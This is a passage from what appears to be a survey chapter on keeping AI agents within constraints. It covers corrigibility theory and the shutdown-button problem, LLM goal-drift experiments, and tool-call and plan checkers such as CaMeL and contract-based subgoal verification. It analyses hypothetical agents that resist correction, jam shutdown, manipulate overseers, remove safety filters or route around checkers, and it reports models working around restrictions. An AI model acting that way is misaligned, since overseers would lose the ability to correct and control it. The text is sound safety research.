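In the self-editing experiments, the guard stopped every unauthorised action because the models couldn't edit it. A more capable agent, with access to code and networks, might find a way around such a guard. It then matters whether the agent has any reason of its own to keep the constraint.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

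Theorists usually study this question with an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives each possible course of events a number that measures how well it meets the agent's goals. If a chess-playing agent stopped caring about chess, it would win fewer games, so the change would be bad by the agent's present goal.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, made this argument precise. In their model, every action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use next. Whether the agent protects its goal depends on how it values the future, and they compared three ways of doing so:

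- A hedonistic agent rates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it edits.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts how each edit would change its later actions.

Suppose the chess agent discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, because no other plan can score higher, and then has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using it, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its edited self would lose games, so it does not change its utility function.

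Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal first policy will adopt only policies that act optimally by its original utility function. The proof is an induction, like the one for the grid robot. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that acts worse after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected utility than the original policy, and an optimal policy will not choose it.

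The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what its edits will do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

### When the constraint is not part of the goal

The theorem protects only what is in the utility function. Suppose the warehouse robot's utility is the number of boxes it delivers, and it delivers 100 a day with its safety filter and 110 without it. The same reasoning that leads the robot to keep its goal also gives it a reason to remove the filter if it can.

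The designer could add a penalty for collisions to the utility function, but the robot would still accept some risk of collision in exchange for enough extra boxes. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of a collision each day without the filter. If the penalty equals the value of 50 boxes, removing the filter still gives an expected 105, so the robot does better without it. A penalty of 200 boxes lowers this to 90, so the robot keeps the filter. If it later learns to drive well enough to cut the risk to 4%, the figure rises to 102 and the robot again does better without the filter. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because every plan with any risk of collision would then be equally bad.

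Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, raise a further objection to penalties. Suppose an agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and may try to correct it. The correction would work against its present goal, so it has a reason to mislead them. Penalising deception gives the agent a reason to look for ways to influence them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider the search itself a design error, even if it would probably fail. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster because its heating coil burns the bread.

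They would apply the same criticism to an external checker, since they think it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could. Runtime assurance depends on the proposer being unable to bypass the checker. This assumption is reasonable for a planner that only outputs waypoints, but harder to defend for an agent that can write and run code, especially if removing the checker would help it reach its goal.

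### Letting people change the goal

An agent that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't manipulate its programmers, and repairs or reports broken safety measures. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new agents or edits itself. They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button.

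The simplest design gives the agent one utility function for when nobody presses the shutdown button and another, which rewards shutting down, for when somebody does. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and each is equally likely. The agent expects 7, but it can get 9 by jamming the button if doing so reduces its utility by 1. If shutting down is worth 15 instead, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

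Utility indifference, a method Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong's work, adds a correction that gives the two cases equal expected utility. Here the correction is 6, so the agent gets 10 either way and won't give up any utility to jam the button. But the method creates two new problems.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to avoid building machines that ignore the shutdown signal. Suppose it can save effort worth 0.1 by building a digger of this kind. If somebody presses the button, the digger keeps going, which lowers the value of shutdown from 4 to −100. The correction rises to make up the difference, so the agent gets 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed. It will therefore build the digger for any saving at all, no matter how dangerous the result.

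The agent can also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The correction is based on the utility the agent would expect if the button weren't pressed, which is now 10. The arm therefore doubles the agent's expected utility without changing the coin. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

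### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, develops the indifference method for an agent whose goals and constraints people can revise many times. The agent has two reward functions. The payload defines its current goals and constraints, and authorised people can replace it through an input terminal. The container, which is meant to last for the agent's whole life, pays out whatever the current payload specifies. When the payload changes, the container also adds a balancing term,

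V_old − V_new,

where each V is the total reward that the agent could expect from its present state if that payload stayed in place for ever.

One of Holtman's examples is an agent that runs a car factory. Its first payload gives 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People later decide they prefer electric cars and upload a payload that deducts 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can build ten cars per step. With ten steps left and no discounting, the old payload would earn the agent 200 points and the new one 100, so the change would reduce its total by 100 points. The balancing term adds those 100 points back, so the total is 200 whether or not the change happens.

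Holtman proves two properties for agents that plan perfectly in a Markov decision process. The first is that the agent always takes the same action as an agent whose current payload will never change, because after a change the new payload and the balancing term together are worth exactly V_old. Changing the payload therefore never brings a gain, which removes the incentive to build the arm in the coin example. The second is that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal. This requires that the signals inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

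Both properties concern how the agent chooses, not what happens around it. Holtman can therefore extend them to a learning agent from the moment it starts running, when it may know almost nothing about its surroundings. For the same reason, they don't guarantee that a robot will never hit a wall.

### What the toy worlds show

In simulations of the factory over 25 steps, the agent could also lobby. A lobbying step produced nine petrol cars instead of ten and delayed the people's decision by L steps. The agent with the balancing term never lobbied. Without the term, the agent lost 2 points by lobbying but gained 10 for each step of delay. It lobbied at every value of L above zero that Holtman tested, and at the highest values the people never made the change.

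In a second simulation, the people would disable the factory's petrol machinery if it kept building petrol cars after the update. The agent with the balancing term now lobbied to delay the update when L was between 0.4 and 0.8. It planned as if its old payload would last for ever. In that plan it would ignore the update and the people would attack, so delaying the update also delayed the predicted attack. At higher values of L, it stopped lobbying before the update. Holtman finds this encouraging, but one toy world is weak evidence that more powerful agents will be safer.

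Planning as if nothing will change has other drawbacks, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one run, just before the switch to electric cars, the agent stopped production to build extra petrol machinery that it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on its electric machinery, which broke down soon after the switch. Adding a penalty to the payload fixed the maintenance problem.

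This indifference matters when a constraint becomes stricter, because the robot must already be in the new safe set when the change takes effect. If the manager announces that an aisle will close at noon, an indifferent robot has no reason to leave it beforehand, so the old constraint would have to require the robot to prepare.

### Who may amend a constraint?

In Holtman's design, the people who control the terminal decide this question. Because the agent is indifferent to who they are, it gains nothing by keeping an intruder out, so the terminal needs its own protection. The agent also won't protect people from their own mistakes. If they change their minds again and go back to wanting petrol cars, it builds them. Holtman lists other gaps, including that the agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts or build other agents that have no terminal.

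If nobody can amend a constraint, errors in it are permanent. Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is x ≤ 10 and the owners build a new wall at x = 8. The robot will keep obeying the old limit and drive into the new wall. If the limit is part of its utility function, the robot also has a reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of realistic agents. A permanent constraint is therefore reasonable only if it is simple and its designers are confident that it will still be right years later.

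If the agent can amend the constraint, the constraint is just another subgoal. The same is true in practice if the agent can talk its principal into any amendment it wants. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. That condition is hard to enforce because, as Holtman notes, nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, so the safety layer tries to remove the incentive to manipulate instead.

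A designer can divide the authority, for example by letting warehouse staff change waypoints but letting only safety engineers change the limit. The guarantee is then that the robot always keeps the current limit and that only the engineers can change it.

### Language models under pressure

Language models don't maximise an explicit utility function, so these theorems don't predict what they will do. But there is evidence that they sometimes treat restrictions as obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its models worked around restrictions while pursuing tasks. These cases had minimal real-world impact, but a month earlier Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents from cybersecurity tests.

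Models can also depart from their instructions gradually. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's text, set the model's goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the model received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered a change. The drift score compares the model's investments with those from a run without this pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into shares that fit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

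The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. The two more capable models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the model to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

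In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to minimising emissions. Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters. Models were more likely to keep the wrong shares they already held than to buy more of them. This is a concern for constraints that require an agent to undo something, because the agent can break them by doing nothing.

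Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with one token repeated for the same length caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main reason. Filling the phase with meaningless replies from the model caused much more drift. This suggests models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

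### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They ran each test in the fund with ten random seeds. Under the original pressure, all the newer models kept the profit goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. That is a clear improvement, but after ten clean runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% per run at the 95% confidence level.

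The models were less reliable when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more quarters with the original profit goal in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. When the inherited history included 32 quarters spent pursuing another goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten quarters. The others put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones.

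A long-running agent is in a similar position whenever it resumes work from another agent's log. A safety filter that reads only a robot's position and speed is not affected by this.

Two further tests examined whether models accept authorised changes to their instructions and reject unauthorised ones. In the first, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters but left the model's own history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude generally switched. In the second, a user message contradicted the system prompt. The two GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, despite its drift elsewhere, while both Gemini models usually followed the user. A model that did well on one test could therefore do badly on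 the other.

The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from the inherited history, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from a model under pressure. The assigned goal there was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first, so a high drift score could reflect a defensible moral choice. Each environment had only two competing goals, and neither tested whether an agent would keep a required constraint while its other goals changed.

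### Following revised instructions

*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation with 181 tasks for agents that use web browsers. A user might ask for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rule out overnight flights, then allow them if daytime flights cost over $150 more, and finally ask for nonstop flights only. A revision can add a requirement, replace one, or replace one only if a condition holds. Each arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results. Tasks average about seven requirements, and the agent has to meet all those in force at the end.

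| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with all requirements met | Revisions followed by a suitable immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% |

Even the best agent missed at least one requirement in more than half of the tasks. An agent could respond suitably to a revision at first and still not meet the associated requirements by the end. Gemini met 72.0% of these requirements when its immediate response was suitable and 69.6% when it wasn't. In one case, an agent correctly worked out that a revision had made a cheaper option acceptable, then chose a more expensive one.

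Not all of these failures come from the revisions. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents 30 of the tasks again with every requirement stated at the start. Receiving the requirements one at a time improved the result in 32% of the comparisons, worsened it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. These tasks only added requirements, so the comparison doesn't cover replacements. A requirement also counted as unmet if the agent never got far enough to receive it, so the scores partly measure ability. The judge was a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the models tested.

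An agent seems to benefit from a single, current statement of its instructions. On a subset of tasks, DeepSeek met 64.7% of the requirements when the system added each revision to the earlier messages. When the system instead rewrote all the instructions into one up-to-date request after each revision, this rose to 71.8%, and the agent needed fewer steps. Deleting the agent's interaction history without rewriting the instructions had almost no effect, and restarting the browser made things worse.

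## Can language-model agents write their own subgoals inside a fixed task contract?

Language models don't reliably follow revised instructions, so a designer who needs a limit to hold can't rely on the model to enforce it. Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to read a file, send a payment or change a server's settings. Many systems have a checker inspect each call before the program carries it out, but checking calls one at a time isn't enough for an agent that writes its own plan.

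### Two harmless actions that cause harm together

Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. It can select an unreviewed version, record a review of that version, or route production traffic (requests from real users) to the selected version. The task permits each of these actions, but real users must never reach an unreviewed version, so the agent may route traffic to the version only after recording a review of it.

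A checker that only compares each call with a list of permitted actions can't keep production traffic away from unreviewed software. Selecting an unreviewed version is harmless while production traffic goes elsewhere, and routing traffic is harmless if the selected version has passed review. But if the list permits both actions, the agent can select an unreviewed version and then route traffic to it. Removing routing from the list would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from routing traffic to reviewed versions. A check of the final state would find the violation only after real users had reached the unreviewed software.

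The checker therefore needs a record of what has already happened, just as a shield that limits acceleration needs the robot's last two positions. In this example, recording whether a review has followed the selection would be enough. A designer who foresees this can add that fact to the state and still check one call at a time. Longer tasks make it harder to foresee every combination that matters.

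Changing subgoals makes this worse. Suppose the agent has selected the unreviewed version and then replaces its subgoal with "get production to respond", which it can achieve without a review. Every action in the new plan is on the permitted list, but Zhu and Wang's checker rejects the new subgoal before the agent routes traffic.

### The contract and its subgoals

Their checker works from a task contract that the principal has approved. The contract specifies:

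- the sequences of actions the agent may take
- the states it must never enter
- what must be true when the task is finished
- the resources it may use, such as particular accounts or servers
- its outstanding obligations, such as a review.

The contract uses a fixed vocabulary of states and actions. The agent may explain its plans in ordinary language, but the explanation does not affect the checker's decision. Only the principal can approve a change to the contract, and a changed contract starts a new run.

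The agent's subgoals form a graph below the main task. Each has one parent and comes with its own possible action sequences, end condition, resources and obligations. To add or replace a subgoal, or hand one to another agent, the agent must submit evidence, which Zhu and Wang call a witness. The checker accepts the change only if all of these conditions hold:

- The parent is active, and the evidence refers to the current policy, state and graph.
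- Both the parent and the contract still permit every action sequence that could follow.
- None of these sequences enters a forbidden state at any point, or breaks a condition that an active subgoal needs to preserve.
- The subgoal uses no resources beyond its parent's, and it keeps every obligation that the agent hasn't demonstrably met.
- Completing the subgoal and any remaining work would achieve the parent's end condition.

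The second condition does most of the work. In symbols, it is

K ⊆ P ∩ t⁻¹L,

where K is the set of sequences that could follow the change, P is the set that the parent still permits, L is the set that the contract permits, and t is the sequence of actions so far. The expression t⁻¹L means whatever remains of the contract's sequences after t. Once the agent has selected the unreviewed version, the contract lets it stop there, record a review, or record a review and then route traffic. A plan to route traffic immediately is not in this set, so the checker rejects it.

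Each subgoal allows only sequences that its parent still allows, and this holds at every level up to the contract. A long chain of revisions therefore can't take the agent outside the contract, whereas an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions can gradually drift outside it. The agent can still change its methods, because a new subgoal has to fit the parent's remaining sequences, not those of the subgoal it replaces.

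Two subgoals that are safe separately may still conflict. For example, one might select an unreviewed version while the other routes traffic. The checker therefore lets the agent act on only one subgoal and its chain of parents at a time. To pursue several subgoals together, the agent must request a join, and the checker examines every order in which their steps could occur. The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 252 for two subgoals with five different steps each to 924 for two with six each. Zhu and Wang's implementation accepts at most 256 sequences for a subgoal, so it would refuse the larger join.

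### When evidence expires

An accepted subgoal may stop being safe if the rules or the surroundings change. The checker numbers each version of the policy and the relevant state, and the evidence includes the numbers of the versions it is based on. If the principal's organisation tightens a rule, or an observation reveals that a server has a new owner, all evidence based on the old version expires. The agent can't take any protected action until the checker re-examines its current subgoals. This guards against the failure in the self-editing experiments, where programs kept acting on a stored permission after a new rule had cancelled it.

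The checker can also return an unknown result, for example when an observation is missing, and it treats this as a refusal. Its fallback is always to do nothing, which suits a software deployment but not a machine that is already moving.

The checker runs a second check just before each action. It confirms that the subgoal is still active, that its evidence is current and that the action comes next in a permitted sequence. It then issues a single-use reservation for that exact action. A separate component, the commit adapter, carries out the action and updates the record in a single step. If the policy changes before the adapter acts, the reservation expires too.

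### What the theorem guarantees

Zhu and Wang prove that the agent's actions always form a sequence the contract permits, that no action leads to a forbidden state in the model, and that the agent never exceeds its resources or drops an unmet obligation. The proof is an induction like the one for the grid robot, except that writing a subgoal now counts as a step. At the start, every possible future is safe. Accepting a subgoal can only select from futures that the checker has found safe. Taking an action moves the agent one step along such a future, so the rest of it is also safe. If the policy or state changes, the agent cannot act again until the checker has rerun its checks.

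The theorem assumes that every protected action passes through the checker, as in Wan and colleagues' no-bypass assumption, and that the adapter carries out exactly the action the checker approved. The model must cover every relevant effect of each action, and the sequences listed for a subgoal must include every sequence it could lead to. The checker must be correct, its updates must not overlap, and the original task must be safe. The theorem also assumes only one principal and one contract.

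Complete coverage of effects is probably the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose routing traffic to a reviewed version also exposes a customer database, but the contract has no variable for the database. The agent then leaks the data even though the theorem still holds. Zhu and Wang's second theorem guarantees that the contract's end condition holds if the agent completes the main task, but not that the agent will ever complete it.

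### Forty-eight pairs of tasks

To test the checker, Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had the same contract, starting state and tools, but one plan stayed within the contract and the other deviated from it, for example by widening a subgoal's resources or taking actions in the wrong order. Zhu and Wang compared their checker with five simpler ones.

| Checker | Deviating cases stopped (of 48) | Cases that reached a forbidden state |
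|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| List of actions and resources for each subgoal | 9 | 33 |
| Each action against its stated purpose | 9 | 33 |
| Final state only | 4 | 33 |
| Whole plan and full history | 37 | 0 |
| Zhu and Wang | 48 | 0 |

All six checkers let all 48 harmless cases finish. Zhu and Wang's checker stopped 38 of the deviating cases before the agent took any protected action. In five more, it suspended the agent after the version changed. In the remaining five, it allowed the first steps and then refused an out-of-order action.

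The comparison with the history-aware checker best shows what the extra evidence adds. That checker had the contract's permitted sequences, the effects of each action, and all the agent's past and proposed actions. It missed 11 cases: five used resources outside the subgoal's scope, five relied on expired evidence, and one combined subgoals without the required evidence. None of the 11 reached a forbidden state. The checker was bound to miss these cases because it had no information about resource limits, versions or joins. The result shows that a checker needs this information if the contract depends on it, but not that Zhu and Wang's design would beat another checker that had it.

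These tests also didn't involve a language model; scripts proposed the subgoals. Half of the task templates took their structure from public benchmarks, but Zhu and Wang designed the deviations themselves. The tests are good evidence that the checker follows its own rules, but they reveal little about how often a real model would manage to submit valid evidence, and an agent that can't do so gets nothing done. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for small contracts, since the checker typically took 84 microseconds to decide on a subgoal.

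The design doesn't cover several situations that real agents face. Someone has to translate a request in ordinary language into a contract before the guarantee applies. If two departments each give the agent a contract, the checker rejects the combination because it has no rule for settling conflicts between principals. It also can't control effects that bypass the adapter, and it can't undo actions the agent has already taken.

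### Rules for single tool calls

Most other systems check smaller units than a subgoal. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the system asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. The last option offers no guarantee, because it leaves the decision with the model that proposed the action.

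Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent they asked to write and run risky code. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's code lacked the flaw it was supposed to have. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. People then inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run.

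In tests with a robot arm, the agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds, while the agent's whole run took about 10 to 25 seconds.

These results are strong for risks that someone has already described, since Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test set's risk descriptions. When a language model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of these rules were too narrow and protected only the files that appeared in the examples. Checking a rule's condition before an action requires only the current state and the proposed action. To prevent the bad deployment, the rule's writer would have to foresee the combination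 and ensure that the state recorded the review.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a second test to each call. The agent sends a structured request with a written justification. One test compares the request with the policy, using the true state of the system, which the model can't fully see. The other checks whether the request is consistent with its justification and with what the model was shown. In a benchmark on the paper's own prototype for managing cloud servers, the policy test blocked 93% of the unsafe requests and the consistency test blocked the other 7%. The two tests added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds.

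A request must pass both tests, so one that the policy forbids fails even if its justification is persuasive. But the model writes the justification, and a model that learned to write consistent ones might get the remaining 7% through, so only the policy test protects against every possible proposer.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, checks where data came from to defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that CaMeL uses two language models. One sees the user's request and writes the plan as a restricted Python program. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address, but cannot use tools. Each value carries labels that record its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels, for example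 to confirm that a new password came from the user.

Hidden instructions can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the plan. This blocks one important way for an outsider to give an agent new subgoals. It doesn't stop the planning model from writing a bad plan on its own, and the policies still apply to only one call at a time.

### Checking a whole plan in advance

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the entire plan before the agent calls any tool. Their program, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite automaton, and a model checker searches every path through it, much as in Gordon's method for agents that edit their plans. If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the language model tries to repair the plan. Loops in the automaton can run any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

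In one test, an agent worked in a security centre and could disconnect a computer that an attacker might have taken over. Its seven rules included one requiring approval before disconnecting a computer and another requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opened. The ticket rule is a liveness property, so no check of a single call can enforce it. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote by hand, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so the gap illustrates the difference in method but doesn't measure how often it matters. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to requests designed to produce them.

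These systems may block a considerable amount of useful work. CaMeL and CaMeLoT blocked the same 17 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python is hard to analyse in advance, partly because errors can send a program along paths that are difficult to trace. CaMeLoT reduces this problem by accepting only a small part of the language.

An advance check covers only the plan it examined. If the agent writes a new subgoal halfway through, the new plan needs its own check, starting from the current state and accounting for what the agent has already done. Zhu and Wang accept that rechecking everything after each change may be the right choice for small plans. Their evidence for each change is meant for longer tasks, where a full recheck would repeat a lot of work.

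Other systems monitor the order of events as the agent runs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe Agent-C in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Agent-C applies temporal-logic rules while the model writes a tool call, so the model can produce only calls that comply. They report perfect compliance on retail and airline benchmarks.

Agent Behavioral Contracts is a system in which a contract lists preconditions, invariants and recovery steps. The contract must hold with at least a chosen probability over a set number of steps, so it is weaker than an invariant that must always hold. The system detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed.

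### One component that sees the whole state

Several agents working at once create another gap. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone is within the budget, but if both agents check the balance before either spends, they can spend a total of $105,000.

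In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central meta-agent reads the whole state and accepts a change only if every invariant would still hold afterwards. A human expert writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field. A language model then derives the invariants and the agents' roles from it.

One of Sterling's applications concerns payment for drug tests under an Arizona health programme. The programme pays for three detailed tests in 90 days if the patient has gone more than 90 days without a positive result, but at most one every seven days if the last positive result is more recent. Suppose a patient under the 90-day limit has a negative detailed test on 23 March and a positive quick test on 26 March, and the clinic orders another detailed test that day. A billing agent with an old record would count this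 as the second of the three allowed tests. But the positive result has moved the patient to the seven-day limit, and the last detailed test was three days ago, so the programme won't pay. The meta-agent has the current clinical record and can reject the order.

Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if the agents were designed to cause harm. The proof relies on the meta-agent always being able to refuse a change and leave the state as it was, which works because budgets and records stay the same until someone changes them. The theorem doesn't protect against a badly chosen invariant, and a human supervisor may commit changes that violate the invariants.

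The systems differ mainly in how much of a task they examine at once.

| System | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | One action in the current state | Before each action |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops | One request, against policy and its justification | Before each action |
| CaMeL | Where the data in a tool call came from and who may read it | Before each tool call |
| CaMeLoT | Every path through a plan | Before the plan starts |
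| Agent-C | The order of tool calls | While the model writes a call |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | Conditions over a number of steps | During the run |
| Agentic Redux | The whole state after a proposed change | Before each change |
| Zhu and Wang's checker | Everything a subgoal could lead to, then each action | When a subgoal changes and before each action |

### Does every agent need three layers?

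These systems put their checks at different points, and Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single point is enough. Their May 2026 position paper describes a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone's rest. Before the robot sets off, a user layer checks that its plan follows the request and the home's rules. An operational layer then checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits the force of its arm and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

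The argument depends on when information becomes available. A room may be open or closed when the robot arrives, so a checker that examines only the plan can't determine whether the visit is safe. Even if the room is open, someone may step in front of the robot, so a checker that stops monitoring once the robot sets off can't prevent a collision. This part of the argument is sound, and it applies to software too. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies as advance checks. The other six depended on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a file.

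An agent doesn't necessarily need three separate layers, because one checker could examine the plan at the start, the room on arrival and each movement as it happens. Bensalem and colleagues don't claim that such a checker is logically impossible, but they count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. By that definition, no working single checker could be a counterexample to the claim that three layers are needed. That leaves a reasonable engineering argument for separate layers, which is that explicit boundaries let people test and audit each part separately.

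Some of their other premises are questionable. They dismiss worst-case bounds as too conservative for practical use, but a safe set is a worst-case bound, and how much it restricts a machine depends on the task. They argue that one layer can't handle both the surroundings and the movement, because the verdict on the surroundings has to stay fixed while the robot moves. But it has to stay fixed only because of how they link their layers. A predictive safety filter doesn't need a fixed verdict, since it repeats its whole check at every step. They also assume that an execution can still go wrong after the first two layers have approved it. This is true of robots, but a payment system that completes each transaction fully or not at all may have little need for the third layer.

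An agent that writes its own subgoals also disrupts the order of the layers. It makes part of its plan after seeing the room, so the check that the plan is authorised has to be repeated during the run. The three-layer design allows for this by sending revised plans back to the user layer. For such agents, how often each check is repeated may matter more than the number of layers.

The paper's numbers also need care. Bensalem and colleagues assume, for illustration, that the three layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The chance that all three succeed is then at least 0.77, however their failures are related. A second formula adds the chances that two layers fail together and gives 0.83. This is an upper bound, not the tighter lower bound the paper calls it, because the formula leaves out a correction for runs in which all three fail. With that correction, the paper's own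 figure is 0.826. Another formula, also exact, gives 0.857 for the same probability, so the illustrative inputs contradict each other. Even at 0.857, at least one layer would fail in about one run in seven.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers another case for layers, one that doesn't depend on physical movement, using the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. A checker can enforce a rule that only approved suppliers may receive orders, or that purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval, because the rules are precise and the relevant facts are available before the agent acts. To enforce the spending rule, the checker must remember earlier orders, or the agent could avoid approval by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500. But a requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended to check automatically before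 each action, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review.

Koch also recommends limiting the agent's tools and credentials before it starts, which reduces the number of rules the checker needs. If a purchasing agent has no credentials for the payroll system, a new subgoal can't give it access, so the checker needs no rule about payroll.

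## Can constraints about meaning and harm be stated as sets never to leave?

Many of the limits people want an agent to keep resemble fairness to suppliers more than a spending limit. For example, an agent that sells heaters online should not deceive its customers.

### What a rule against deception lacks

The rule "stay one metre from the wall" provides everything needed for a proof. A sensor measures the distance, the dynamics determine the next distance for each action, and nobody disputes where the boundary is.

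A constraint against deception would need a state that includes what the customer believes, which no sensor measures, and dynamics that predict how each sentence changes those beliefs. Suppose the agent writes "no customer has ever returned this heater" about a heater that went on sale yesterday. The sentence is true, but one customer will conclude that the heater is reliable, while another will check the launch date. People also disagree about the boundary, since some would call the sentence deceptive and others ordinary salesmanship.

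Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, discuss the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the checker would need a very detailed model of it. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful would avoid this, but would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs. Harm is also a vague term, and people disagree about edge cases.

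A designer can always enforce a narrower rule, such as requiring every price the agent quotes to match the shop's database. A program can check this exactly, but the sentence about returns would pass. Researchers have therefore tried to learn broader boundaries from outcomes or labelled examples.

### Learning when recovery is still possible

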